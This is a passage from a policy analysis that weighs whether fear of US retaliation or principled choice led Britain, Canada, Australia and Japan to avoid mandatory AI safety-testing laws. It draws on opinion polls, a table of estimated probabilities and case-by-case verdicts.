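The testing duty might not have survived so easily, because Article 32 was a small part of a large bill and lawmakers could have removed it without losing the subsidies they wanted. South Korea did keep the article when American trade associations asked for a delay, but keeping a law requires no action and is therefore easier than passing one. South Korea's vote shows that a middle power could legislate before the threats began. Only its refusal to delay the law offers much evidence about resisting them.

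### What the polls add

Polls make it unlikely that voter opposition explains why Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan stopped short of binding testing duties. Such opposition would be a third explanation, separate from regulatory chill and principled choice.

- **Britain.** The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in late 2024. When they asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, 72% chose laws and regulations. In the same survey, 88% thought it important that the government or a regulator could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. In January 2025 YouGov asked 2,344 adults about a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 87% supported it. The campaign group ControlAI paid for that poll.
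- **Canada.** Leger polled more than 1,500 adults online in August 2025. It found that 85% thought governments should regulate AI tools to ensure ethical and safe use, including 57% who felt this strongly.
- **Australia.** The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, with about 1,000 in Australia. Of the Australians, 77% thought AI regulation was necessary and 30% thought current laws and safeguards were adequate.
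- **Japan.** In an earlier KPMG study with the University of Queensland, published in 2023 and covering about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules were enough to make AI safe to use.

Most of these questions are about AI regulation in general, so respondents may have been thinking about deepfakes or job losses. Only the YouGov question describes a frontier testing rule, and that rule is a condition for release, which is stricter than anything Labour is known to have planned. None of the questions mentioned a drawback, and support might be lower if pollsters asked about a law that could bring a tariff or delay new models by two weeks. All the polls predate the AI agent incidents of 2026, which may have increased support.

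Public support is weak evidence of a government's motives. Governments often ignore popular ideas, especially when few people base their vote on them. Support was also high in all four countries, so it can't explain why one government might have been frightened and another persuaded.

### Verdicts

The percentages below are rough judgments of how likely it is that fear of an outside party decided the matter.

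| Decision | Prior intention | Outside threat | Change came after it | No new reason on the merits | Chance of chill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain delays its bill, February 2025 | Yes | General, not about testing | Partly | Yes | 65% |
| Britain rules out mandatory testing, December 2026 | Weak by then | General, plus recent loss of access to models | Yes | Mostly | 55% |
| Canada's bill lapses, January 2025 | Yes | Tariffs, over the border | Yes, but by accident | No, Parliament closed | 5% |
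| Canada declines to revive it, June 2025 | Under the previous prime minister | Specific, over a digital tax | Yes | No | 30% |
| Australia drops its guardrails, December 2025 | Yes | General | Yes | No | 20% |
| Japan chooses a law without penalties, 2025 | No | None about testing | No | No change to explain | 10% |

Britain is the most likely case of chill. The government had promised the law in its manifesto, and insiders linked the first delay to Washington. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* reports that the committee chair Chi Onwurah asked whether the bill's absence was a response to criticism from JD Vance and Elon Musk. No new argument against testing appeared between the promise of November 2024 and the reports of February 2025.

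The main doubt is whether a bill was ready. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributes the repeated delays to fear of an American backlash, but cites a senior Labour source who said there were "no hard proposals" for what the law would look like. Another source said a bill had existed before Christmas. If the senior source was right, ministers may have used the new American president as an excuse for being late. *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025), a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes only a "possible" shift in policy.

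The delay of June 2025 is less suspicious, because the wish to include copyright was a new reason, though a convenient one.

There is evidence for both explanations of the December 2026 refusal. If Reynolds meant what he said about losing access to frontier models, he came close to admitting anticipatory chill. His fear had some basis. Two months earlier, Narayan told Parliament in the statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that ministers had been working with the developers and the US government "to retain access" to unreleased models for the UK institute. A government in such talks would have had good reason not to annoy Washington with a law.

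Even if the government gave up on mandatory testing on the merits, the British state had not settled on the view that testing should stay voluntary. Narayan's statement said Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess their own risks. Business Quarter reported that, the day before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, called for independent evaluation to become an established requirement before commercial release. She compared it to safety checks on aircraft and medicines.

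But a thoroughly frightened government would probably not have tabled the October clause on AI incidents, which Smith expected to reach developers anywhere in the world. Reynolds also had two reasons that did not depend on retaliation, and by December Labour had let its promise fade for so long that it had little intention of keeping it. Most likely, fear of Washington caused the first delay and the bill never recovered its momentum. If so, the chill of 2025 did more damage to the bill than anything Reynolds feared in 2026.

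Canada's bill lapsed by accident when Parliament closed. Nobody gave it up to please Trump, so this is almost certainly not a case of regulatory chill.

The choice not to revive the bill is harder to judge. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, argued that Canada could not constrain the technology alone, and a new prime minister had different priorities. But Solomon spoke in the same month that Canada withdrew its digital tax under American pressure, and a cabinet seeking a trade deal would have noticed that an AI law would fall mostly on American companies. The same government's later bill to regulate social media and chatbots, which are also mostly American, makes regulatory chill less likely. A principled choice is the better explanation, but confidence is low because no insider has described the discussion.

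**Australia** changed its mind on the merits, for reasons the Productivity Commission had published before Trump's threat of August 2025. The consultations had also continued through the first months of American trade pressure. In May, Davis (2025) described them as still under way. In November 2026 Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, promised mandatory safeguards for frontier developers while the American threats still stood. His promise is hard to explain if fear of those threats had decided the matter a year earlier, although the attack on a Medicare website had by then given him a much stronger reason to act.

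We therefore conclude, with moderate confidence, that the choice was principled. "Principled" describes only the kind of reason the government had, not how well it explained that reason.

**Japan** made a principled choice (high confidence). Its government never adopted the ruling party's outline, so Japan does not meet the test of prior intention. Its preference for voluntary rules also predates Trump's return. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 launched the Hiroshima Process, which asks advanced AI developers to follow a voluntary code. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that company reporting under the process is voluntary so that no country holds back its own industry. If so, the pressure on Japan came from competition and existed while Washington still favoured safety rules.

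Japan may still have held back because it feared an American reaction, since it relies on the United States for its defence and has long avoided disputes over technology. Researchers could test this through interviews like those in Ontario, asking officials who worked on the outline in 2024 whether anyone had warned them about the American reaction.
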